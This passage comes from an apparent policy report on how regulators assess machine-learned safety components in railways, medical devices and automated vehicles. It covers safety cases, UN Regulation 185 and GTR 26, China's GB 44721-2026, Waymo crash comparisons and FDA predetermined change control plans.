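TR 5469, published in January 2024, is voluntary and contains no requirements. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists it as current. A newer series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is also voluntary but is meant to go further. The German standards body DIN lists the first part as a project that will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safeguards around AI, and for AI as a development tool. BSI describes the series as a guide for professionals who develop safety-related systems.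 The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain worked examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so TR 5469 is the safer document to cite for now.

### The clinician as a safeguard

Medicine relies heavily on a person to make the decision. A doctor can look at the scan and reject a false alarm. But as EPSF points out for railway maintenance, an operator can't question a warning that never came. Whether a person catches cases the system misses depends on what that person examines.

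Suppose software misses 10% of tumours and a doctor working alone misses 20%. If the doctor reads every scan independently, together they miss 2%. If the doctor reads only the scans the software has flagged, they miss at least 10%. If the doctor reads every scan but looks less carefully after an all-clear, and so misses half of the tumours the software missed, they miss 5%.

Doctors also get little practice at catching such errors. If 5 in 1,000 patients have a tumour, the software gives a false all-clear once in 2,000 scans. A doctor who reads 50 scans a day would meet one about every 40 working days.

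EPSF sets several conditions for relying on an operator. The operator needs training in the model's limits, results that a person can interpret, and another way to confirm or reject them. The company should also keep reminding operators that the system can be wrong. These conditions are sensible, but meeting them doesn't show how many errors operators catch.

A second person may be a more independent check than a second network. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that different image networks agreed more closely on which images they got wrong than different people did. To keep the doctor's judgment independent, a hospital can have the doctor record an opinion before seeing the software's answer, though this saves less time.

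Reader studies can measure how well this safeguard works if they report results separately for the cases the software got wrong. A higher overall detection rate can hide how rarely doctors correct the software. For example, doctors might find 80 of 100 tumours alone and 92 with software that finds 90. If they accepted all the software's correct findings, they caught only 2 of the 10 tumours it missed, when they would have been expected to find 8 of those 10 by reading independently. A manufacturer that names the clinician as a safeguard should therefore report how often clinicians corrected the software's errors, counting missed cases and false alarms separately.

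## Safety cases and independent assessment

A train builder with good data records, 299 test encounters without a miss, a second detector and a fog monitor still has to show that together they make the train safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument that uses claims backed by evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railway applicants have written safety cases for decades, the FDA recommends one for infusion pumps, and new UN rules require them for self-driving vehicles.

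### A small safety case for the obstacle detector

In a hypothetical safety case, the builder's top claim is that obstacle detection is acceptably safe on one regional line, in daylight without dense fog, at up to 100 km/h. The builder divides this claim into sub-claims that it can support separately.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing 1% of obstacles is acceptable on this line | Records of past obstacles and a risk analysis | Obstacles will not become more common |
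| 2. The detector misses no more than 1% | 299 test encounters without a miss | The tests resemble real encounters |
| 3. The train never runs outside the stated conditions | Tests of the light and fog sensors that stop it | The sensors react before the detector starts to fail |
| 4. The detector in service is the one the team tested | Checksums of the code and weights, hardware records | Cameras do not age faster than expected |
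| 5. Every detection makes the train brake | Full verification of the braking software | The brakes perform as their own approval states |

The argument is the reasoning from the sub-claims to the top claim, and it can fail even if every sub-claim is true. None of the five sub-claims covers unnecessary emergency braking, which can injure standing passengers, so this argument needs a sixth with a limit on false alarms.

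Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. If the team is 95% sure of each of the five sub-claims and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 77% sure that all five are true. If the doubts overlap, the figure is higher, but it can't exceed 95%.

Suppose a reviewer watches a video of the tests and notices that every dummy wore an orange vest, because the site's safety rules required one. Railway trespassers rarely wear them. If the detector misses 10% of people in ordinary clothes, it could still have passed all 299 encounters, but its miss rate in service would be about ten times the limit.

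Engineers call such a counter-argument a defeater. It removes the reason to believe sub-claim 2, though it doesn't prove that the detector misses people without vests. The team has to repeat the tests with people in ordinary clothes. If the detector then fails and the team retrains it, sub-claim 4 doesn't hold either until the team has tested the new model. The safety case links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so the team can see which work to redo.

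### The UN rules on automated driving

Two UN instruments apply this method to self-driving vehicles. UN Regulation No 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No 26 (GTR 26) belongs to a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States and China.

The January 2026 draft of GTR 26 combines four kinds of check:

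1. The manufacturer sets up a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding risks, assigning responsibility and controlling suppliers. An auditor examines it.
2. The manufacturer tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and the authority assesses whether the test environments are credible.
3. The manufacturer writes a safety case with a description of the system, a safety concept, and claims, arguments and evidence. An independent reviewer examines it, and then the authority does.
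4. The authority can run confirmatory tests to see whether the vehicle behaves as the safety case claims.

The audit covers the company's procedures, and the safety case covers the car itself. A company with excellent procedures can still build a car that fails to detect cyclists. If the procedures are poor, even a sound safety case may be out of date after the next software change.

The UN vehicle forum adopted both instruments on 24 June 2026, but neither yet binds any manufacturer directly. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the treaty's members of Regulation 185 in a document dated 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would then enter into force immediately, except in countries that have objected or have chosen not to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road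 for driverless vehicles* put the expected entry into force about a month after the vote, which was too early. GTR 26 has no such waiting period but still needs national legislation.

Under mutual recognition, each authority depends on the competence of the others. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which excerpts the forum's session reports, records Switzerland asking whether the draft's competence requirements also apply to an authority that receives another country's approval. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. This is practical, since a small country could hardly assess every system itself, but a weak assessment in one country could then put a vehicle on the roads of many others.

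In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the assessment section. Until the forum settles this, two assessors could reasonably examine the same safety case in different ways.

### China's mandatory standard

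China published its own binding standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026 to replace a voluntary one. It covers Level 3 systems, which can ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which must reach a safe state without human help. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks: a review of the company's safety capability, an audit of its safety dossier, and confirmatory tests by a third party in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. The carmaker submits the dossier before launch. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix specifies the dossier's contents, including the system's architecture, its risks and the measures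 against them. Regulators can also review the company's safety management system periodically.

These layers closely resemble the UN rules, but China makes the third-party tests part of its compliance regime, whereas the January draft of GTR 26 left confirmatory tests to each country. The difference matters for a learned component because an assessor who reads only the manufacturer's documents might never see the orange vests.

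### American plans

The United States voted for GTR 26 but has no rule that requires a safety case. It came closest with AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed by NHTSA (2024) that would have required applicants to supply independent assessments of their safety processes, including their safety cases. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote.

According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA expected few companies to join the voluntary scheme. Carmakers had objected to the reporting burden, and commenters had raised concerns about the independent assessor. The National Safety Council had wanted a mandatory programme. The scheme was probably always going to attract few applicants, because its checks were demanding and companies could legally deploy their vehicles without joining.

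NHTSA is now working on two other documents. The first is new voluntary guidance to replace its 2017 edition. The agency will publish draft chapters one at a time and combine them later, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. Safety cases are among the possible topics, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

The second is a binding standard. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) states that in March 2026 the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving. By law, these requirements must be objective and practicable. A safety case is a poor fit because deciding whether its argument is convincing is partly a matter of judgement. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, therefore suggests putting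 any safety case requirement in a separate regulation on documents and records.

### Who checks the argument

| Sector and place | Who examines the evidence | Who chooses the examiner | Main object of the examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, EU | Approval authority or its technical service | The manufacturer chooses the authority | Documents, management system and physical tests |
| Cars, US | Nobody outside the company before sale | – | – |
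| Rail, EU | Assessment body, which writes a report for the applicant and the authority | The applicant | How the applicant identified and controlled risks |
| Medical devices, EU | Notified body | The manufacturer | Quality system and technical file, including the clinical evaluation |
| Medical devices, US | FDA reviewers | The FDA | The application, including test results and any clinical studies |

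FDA reviewers have the strongest formal independence, because a manufacturer pays the agency a fee but can't take its application to a more lenient reviewer. European device makers can choose among notified bodies, and railway applicants can choose their assessment body. Competition can shorten waiting times, but it also gives assessors a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult. Accreditation and state supervision are meant to counter that incentive.

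Assessment that relies on documents can miss what a manufacturer hides. For years the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while passing audits by its notified body, TÜV Rheinland. PIP hid the silicone from the auditors, who examined its quality system and design file but not the implants. The auditors also announced their visits; EU law now requires unannounced ones. For a learned component, the equivalent would be for the assessor to run the model on test data the manufacturer has never seen.

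The draft of GTR 26 requires an independent review of the safety case but, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is liable if they approve a system that later proves unsafe. The Alliance wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the project. Such reviewers know the product well and can see confidential data, but their employer loses money if they delay a launch.

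The United Kingdom has asked the UN working group to consider separate approval for an automated driving system that a supplier sells to several carmakers. An authority would then assess the system once instead of once per vehicle type. But the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and the safety case would be split between them. If the supplier assumes that the camera sits 1.4 metres above the road and the carmaker mounts it at 1.9 metres, the vehicle can be unsafe even if each part of the safety case looks sound.

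### What two TÜV assessors found in safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project is a rare case in which outside assessors examined a safety argument for a learned component and published their conclusions. Röhrig describes the work of TÜV Rheinland. The existing European rules for the whole train applied unchanged. The railway software standard advises against AI, and a learned component also fails many of its other requirements, so the standard gave little help. The project therefore had to show separately that each of its own measures worked, and it did not fully succeed.

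The assessors found several parts of the argument unconvincing, possibly because the project had limited data and resources:

- The project did not justify its acceptance criteria and thresholds well enough. TÜV Rheinland also considered the earlier ATO-RISK analysis only partly applicable, because its allowance for barriers depends partly on periodic tests that would reveal a broken one. Such tests are of little use against errors that were in the model from the start.
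- The project used heatmaps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. What they show depends heavily on who interprets them.
- Nobody had examined the software tools used for training. A fault in such a tool can change the finished detector, and users can't fully check its output.
- The project considered channels built on different principles but did not implement them in practice, and it was unclear whether combining the components improved the overall result. One of the project's five pillars, redundancy, was therefore largely a design intention.

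TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reached similar conclusions and added that the system did not achieve the required detection range of 600 metres. A train braking at 1 m/s² needs about that distance to stop from 125 km/h, so a train with a shorter detection range would have to run more slowly. TÜV NORD also judged the argument less mature than is normal for conventional software.

Both organisations nevertheless thought the method suitable in principle if carried out more completely. They were partners in the project, and TÜV Rheinland led the work on the requirements that it later used to judge the safety case. In a real approval, an assessor with such a role would have trouble demonstrating its independence. But the assessors' criticism is more credible because they had some interest in the project's success.

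The assessors also found that the learned detector changed their work. With conventional software, they mostly check whether the developer followed rules, but here they had to judge an argument written for one application, and the result depended heavily on their expertise. A second team might therefore have reached a different verdict on the same safety case. Neither organisation measured how often assessors disagree, although a regulator could do so by giving one safety case to several teams.

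### No frame of reference for auditing AI

The UN vehicle forum has known about this problem since at least March 2025, when the United Kingdom and Germany proposed a working group on AI. Manufacturers were already presenting vehicles in which AI performed safety-critical functions, but according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025), neither vehicle approval authorities nor their technical services had a "frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop such AI.

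The forum set up the group to review existing standards and write guidance on good practice. The one-year schedule proved too ambitious, and the forum revised the group's mandate in March 2026. Sweden supported the revision but pointed out that someone would still have to clarify how authorities and technical services should assess AI.

The group's work so far seems to be mainly drafts. One document on AI in vehicle safety systems, probably the group's own, describes the types of AI and their uses. It treats a retrained model as a new version that needs new validation and assessment. Another draft, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would have manufacturers re-evaluate the safety argument if they detect drift, a gradual change in the model's inputs or performance. These principles are useful, but an auditor would still not know how many labels to check or which test results to reject.

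In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would audit how a company handles its data, models, tests and changes. This would avoid special tests for each product and new approvals for each model update. It would also be cheaper and would suit auditors who already examine management systems, but it would not establish whether the finished model is safe.

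The task may also become harder with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving, from perception to decisions. Japan has raised concerns about these systems, including limited insight into their decisions and difficulty in finding the cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An end-to-end system may have no separate output that reports a pedestrian, so its developer could not write the equivalent of sub-claim 2. The safety case would have to rest almost entirely on how the whole vehicle behaves, and an assessor would have fewer places to look for a hidden weakness.

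### Criticism of safety cases

The oldest criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will usually find evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be unsafe.

The best-known example of a failed safety case is that of a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser failed to examine the work properly. Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases, but he wanted shorter ones, called "risk cases", that the people operating the aircraft would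 understand and use.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one already includes defeaters, which are objections that could undermine its argument, but these help only if somebody has a reason to look for strong ones. A developer can list ten weak objections and answer them all. The assessment would be safer if the assessor wrote down its own objections before reading the developer's answers, much as a doctor can record an opinion before seeing the software's.

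American law may also discourage candour. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation warns that people who sue a manufacturer could obtain its safety case and use it in court. An engineer who writes "we have not tested people without orange vests" creates evidence against the company. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Such protection could make engineers more candid, but it could also prevent an injured person from proving that the company knew about the danger.

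A second criticism, from Consumer Reports, is that without independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. Consumer Reports suggests evaluation by NHTSA or outside experts. The carmakers answer that no country has the capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft UN rules expect, and that reviews before sale would delay vehicles that could prevent accidents. The United Kingdom and Germany made a similar point about capacity to the forum. Limited capacity is a good reason to train assessors and introduce the checks gradually, but a poor reason to leave the claims unchecked, because a safety case too difficult for specialists to assess is also difficult for the manufacturer to get right.

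The third criticism is that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, but within a few years it also moved responsibility to a different regulator and rewrote other safety rules. Nobody can separate the effect of the safety cases from the effect of these other changes. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) also found faulty reasoning in published safety arguments, including some for air traffic control.

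The main defence of safety cases is that the alternatives are worse for learned components. A regulator doesn't need a safety argument if meeting a fixed list of requirements is known to produce safe systems, but nobody has such a list for a pedestrian detector. The evidence from tests, data records and safeguards has to be combined, and a written argument at least gives an assessor specific claims to dispute. In safe.trAIn, the assessors could identify the thresholds, heatmaps and tools that the argument did not justify.

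This is a reasonable defence of safety cases as a way to find gaps, but it doesn't show that assessors find most of them. A regulator could test that quite cheaply by planting known faults, such as the orange vests, in a realistic set of evidence, giving half the assessors the evidence with a safety case and the other half the evidence alone, and counting how many faults each group finds.

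## Monitoring in service and planned updates

Assessors can't find faults that no test has revealed, and many of these appear only after approval, when a product is used in more situations in a month than its developer could stage in years. Regulators therefore want manufacturers to keep collecting evidence from products in use, partly to fill gaps in what could be demonstrated before approval.

While this evidence accumulates, the first users and the people around them bear the risk. Suppose an authority approves 1,500 automated vehicles because it expects at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the EU's indicative figure, but the true rate is 10⁻⁶. If each vehicle runs 4,000 hours a year, the fleet causes six deaths a year instead of 0.6. Three deaths in the first six months would be convincing evidence of a problem, because a fleet that met the target would have only about a 1 in 280 chance of three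 or more deaths in that time.

A smaller fleet would take longer to produce the same evidence, and about as many people would die before the problem became clear. But fewer would die while the authority investigated and stopped the vehicles. If that took three months, a fleet of 1,500 would cause one or two more deaths, and a fleet of 15,000 would cause about 15. Unlike passengers, who can refuse to ride, pedestrians can't opt out of this risk.

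The main argument for accepting this risk is that waiting also leads to deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, cites a RAND Corporation model in which introducing automated cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. The argument depends on the cars being safer from the start, and an authority can't be sure of that at approval.

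### Occurrence and crash reports for cars

The new UN rules on automated driving, which are not yet in force, will require manufacturers to report certain safety-relevant events, called occurrences. UNECE's May 2026 draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for deciding which occurrences are critical. The EU's existing Regulation 2022/1426 makes a similar distinction. A collision that injures someone is critical, while an emergency manoeuvre that prevents a collision is not, although engineers can learn from both.

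In the United States, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021 under a standing general order. A company must report a crash if its automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). NHTSA amended the order in June 2025, and in 2026 it asked the White House budget office to renew approval of the reporting requirements for three years, with changes that NHTSA says reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information.

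Dropping reports of trivial crashes saves work, but the lower count can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose a fleet has 100 reportable crashes in a quarter, 40 of them with only slight damage. If the order stops covering such crashes, the count falls by 40% even though the cars drive as before. Anyone comparing years therefore has to use crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those with injuries.

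The order also collects crash reports but not miles driven, so no one can calculate a crash rate unless companies publish their mileage. And it misses harm that occurs without a collision. The Verge Today describes a driverless Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and says such incidents rarely appear in the reports.

### How Waymo built its comparison group

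Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo reports.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
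| Any reported injury | About 1,023 | About 182 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |

To calculate the injury crash rate for human drivers, Waymo used police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where it operates. It kept only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its cars use, leaving out freeways. It then gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense city centres. The human rate ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

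Waymo also raised the human injury rate to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both vehicles' miles are in the total. Counting crashes would lower the national rate for human drivers from 3.3 to 1.9 per million miles.

These choices are reasonable, and the main finding would hold even if there were quite large errors in them. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. San Francisco matters most because it accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers. If the true human rate there were half of Waymo's estimate, the overall reduction would still be about 76%.

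The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. But Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Both Austin results could be right, since they cover different kinds of crash and different years.

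The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

The human rate covers all drivers, so the comparison shows that Waymo's cars are safer than existing traffic, but not that they match the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo also couldn't adjust the rate for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

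### What the miles show about deaths

The evidence on serious injuries is strong despite the small number of crashes. The three observed are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance (95% confidence interval), far below the 58 expected from human drivers.

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would die over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would have a 21% chance of causing no more than one death over the same distance. RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies only to a fleet with no deaths. The national average is also a poor comparison for city streets, because it includes freeways and country roads.

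About three of Waymo's crashes are classed as involving serious injury or death, so at most about three can have been fatal, apart from any for which the company could not obtain a police report.

Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with the automated system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would avoid many of the fatal mistakes that people make, but it is much weaker evidence about deaths from mistakes that only a machine would make.

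### The freeway ban and the recalls

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo's cars continued to run on city streets.

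The 82% figure excludes freeways, so the ban is consistent with it. The ban also shows why a regulator can't rely on crash statistics alone. A car that drives into a closure without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes to the record, so it slightly improves the crash rate. California acted on the behaviour without waiting for an injury.

Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of November, one of which still had no fix. A system can have a low average crash rate and still have a defect serious enough for a recall, because the fault may matter only in a rare situation.

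### Freezing, recording and replaying on the railway

French rail operators report more than 20,000 safety events a year to EPSF, which uses the reports to find weaknesses before they cause accidents. EPSF's non-binding 2023 note describes what a machine-learned component would need for investigators to keep learning from such events.

Requirement R2 calls for a monitoring process to ensure that each output stays as accurate as it was at approval. This is hard because nobody labels the images that a train records in service. A railway could partly solve the problem by checking the detector against objects whose positions are already known, such as signals. Suppose a train passes 400 signals a day and its detector normally misses two. If the detector misses eight on the day after a workshop replaces the windscreen, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a detector that still averaged two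 misses a day would miss eight or more on only about one day in 900. However, good results with signals would not prove that the detector still recognises people.

EPSF also asks whether anyone can continuously track changes in the world outside the train, and whether the certification of a learned component needs periodic review. A review every few years could catch slow changes, such as the spread of a new type of signal gantry, but not sudden ones.

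Under requirement R3, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did before an incident, for which they need the same input data and the component in the same state. EPSF therefore expects the operator to freeze the learning when the model enters service and to record the inputs in a robust "black box".

What investigators can learn from a replay depends on which data was recorded. Suppose a train hits a person after its detector reported a clear track. The person is easy to see in the raw camera image, but the software that adjusts brightness made the image too dark before passing it to the model. Investigators who had only the darkened version could not tell whether the camera, the software or the weather was to blame. But raw images take up a lot of space. At 25 images a second and 2 megabytes each, one camera produces 180 gigabytes an hour. If the recorder overwrites old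 images after a few hours, it erases the images of any near misses that nobody noticed.

EPSF leaves open whether freezing is enough. A detector that tracks objects from one image to the next also needs information stored from the preceding seconds, so investigators would have to restore that too. Some processors add numbers in an order that varies, which changes the rounding and can occasionally change a borderline answer.

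If every train runs the same frozen model, replaying one incident can also reveal a weakness they all share. EPSF expects investigators to determine quickly whether the component was involved and whether the operator should suspend all identical components.

### A change control plan, part by part

Freezing a model also leaves its mistakes uncorrected. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American medical device law was designed to judge a product at one point in time, so a significant change normally requires a new application. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer seek permission for specific later changes in the same application as the device itself.

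Congress wrote these plans into law. The FDA explains what they should contain in non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August with the same three parts (FDA, 2025). One example in the guidance is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The following version of that example uses invented figures.

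The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more patients to reduce false alarms from ten per bed per day to six. Sensitivity, now 90%, may fall by no more than two percentage points. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the software, whether updates install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The FDA recommends that manufacturers list only a few specific changes, because it can't assess a general promise to improve the product.

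The second part is the modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change:

- **Data:** where the new patient data will come from, who will determine the correct answers, and how the team will keep the test data away from the developers.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, for instance a certain amount of new data.
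- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria.
- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will install the change, inform users, revise the label and monitor the results.

If the new version fails a criterion because of the change itself, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the old version in place.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. Fewer false alarms might lead nurses to respond faster to the remaining alarms. But the retrained model might miss more unstable patients in a small group, such as people with pacemakers, while its average sensitivity stays the same. The manufacturer has to explain how its tests would reveal this.

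The FDA wants the manufacturer to compare each new version with both the original and the version before it. Comparing it with the original keeps the limit at 88%, which prevents the gradual decline that can occur over generations of 510(k) devices.

### A permitted change and a forbidden one

Suppose that in the test the retrained model raises six false alarms per bed per day and detects 819 of 900 episodes of instability (91%). The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 89%, above the limit of 88%. The manufacturer followed the protocol, so it may install the update, revise the label and inform hospitals without a new application.

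In the FDA's example, a manufacturer discovers that its model for detecting instability can also predict it before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new application to make that claim, because its plan contained no method for testing predictions. This applies even if the model's weights are identical, since the claim determines which evidence the FDA needs.

A change on the list can also become unauthorised if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but has to establish the correct answers by a different method, so it will need a new application. Selling a device that deviates from its plan would generally break the law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or a court order.

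The rule on new uses is somewhat flexible. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) says the guidance allows "certain modifications to the indications for use" (the stated conditions and patients for which doctors may use the device). The FDA's example is permission to use it with another device.

### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use this option. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*, 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included a plan. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) reports that three of 27 newly authorised AI devices had one in April 2026, compared with two in March. A difference of one device is too small to indicate a trend, though Innolitics calls it a slight uptick.

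RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that Dabek and colleagues, who studied devices from 2023 to 2025, consider the low use of PCCPs a "missed opportunity" to improve performance. One likely reason for the low use is that a manufacturer has to design its future tests before it knows which improvements it will want. Another is that many devices may change too rarely to justify the work. The low share therefore doesn't show that manufacturers are updating devices without permission, or that the plans have failed.

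### Devices that keep learning

A PCCP usually covers separate updates that the manufacturer tests before release, but a continuously learning device changes while doctors are using it. If 1,000 hospitals start with the same model and each copy learns from local patients, there will soon be 1,000 different models. Testing each on 299 cases would take 299,000 cases, and the results would be out of date as soon as the models changed again.

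A device that keeps learning in service can treat its own mistakes as correct answers. Suppose it wrongly reports that a scan is normal, a busy doctor accepts the result, and the hospital records the patient as healthy. Training on that record then reinforces the error.

The FDA will consider automatic updates case by case and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on how far the software may change. The German notified bodies start from a stricter position. Their joint questionnaire on AI in medical devices treats devices that learn in the field as not certifiable unless the manufacturer ensures that they stay within the limits it has validated. In practice the two positions may be closer than they sound, because both depend on tested limits. For railways, EPSF would freeze the model altogether.

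Two EU laws cover planned changes. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a change that could affect an approved device's safety or performance generally needs the notified body's approval. The AI Act's rule is closer to the American one. If a high-risk system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't trigger a new assessment under the Act. This rule will matter for medical devices only once the high-risk requirements apply to them in August 2028. Even then, an update that needs no new assessment under the AI Act could still need approval under device law.

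In 2023, Britain's MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), including, for example, that a plan should be focused and based on evidence. The principles are not binding, and they don't make one country's authorisation valid in another. A manufacturer may therefore have to keep selling an old version in one market after updating the device elsewhere.

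### When an update invalidates old evidence

Some earlier evidence remains valid after an update. How much depends on what changed, as these hypothetical changes to a driverless car illustrate.

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| New text on a passenger screen that is separate from the driving system | All the driving evidence | None |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | Verification of the braking software | Detection tests, including whether a second detector now shares its errors |
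| Different camera | Verification of the braking software | Detection tests and validation of the simulated camera |
| Permission to use freeways | Results from city streets | Scenarios, tests and crash comparisons for freeways |

UN Regulation No 156 requires car manufacturers to have a process for judging whether a software update affects an approved system. If it does, they have to go back to the approval authority. This works well when engineers can trace the effects of a change, but they can't trace the effects of retraining a component by comparing its old and new weights.

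Road mileage is the hardest evidence to carry over from one version to the next, because it takes so long to collect. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software and hardware versions, which the company pools because splitting the miles would leave too few for reliable statistics on each version. Its previous analysis (Waymo, 2026) covered a little over 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the next three months, or nearly 4 million a week.

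Suppose a new version drives 5 million miles, which would take the fleet about nine days. At Waymo's average rate, it would be expected to have 3.4 injury crashes, or 6.7 if the update had doubled the risk. An alarm set to go off at seven crashes would miss about half of such bad updates and would also go off for about one in 19 updates that left the risk unchanged. For serious injuries, even the human rate would produce only about one crash in 5 million miles, so the new version's record would be almost no help in detecting a change.

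Waymo has a good answer to this objection. It approves each new version by testing it against acceptance criteria before release, not by counting accumulated miles, and then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. On this view, miles driven by earlier versions remain relevant because they are evidence about the company's ability to recognise a safe version.

But for that purpose, evidence should be counted in releases rather than miles. If a company has made 50 releases without a serious fault, then by the 3/n rule the chance of such a fault in the next one could still be as high as 6%, however far each version drove. Even this assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones. If the company replaces separate detectors with a single end-to-end model, or moves from dry cities to snowy ones, its release process has to catch new kinds of faults. The company can limit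 the harm from a missed fault by giving the new version to a few cars first and keeping the old one ready to reinstall.

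## What frontier AI rules could take from the three sectors

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. A developer trains one model and offers it to millions of people, who use it to write software, ask about their health or carry out long tasks online. The laws on these models focus on rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping its developer's control. As with an obstacle detector, the evidence has to come from tests, safeguards and monitoring.

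### What developers have to show now

| Instrument | Legal force | Main evidence | Independent check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
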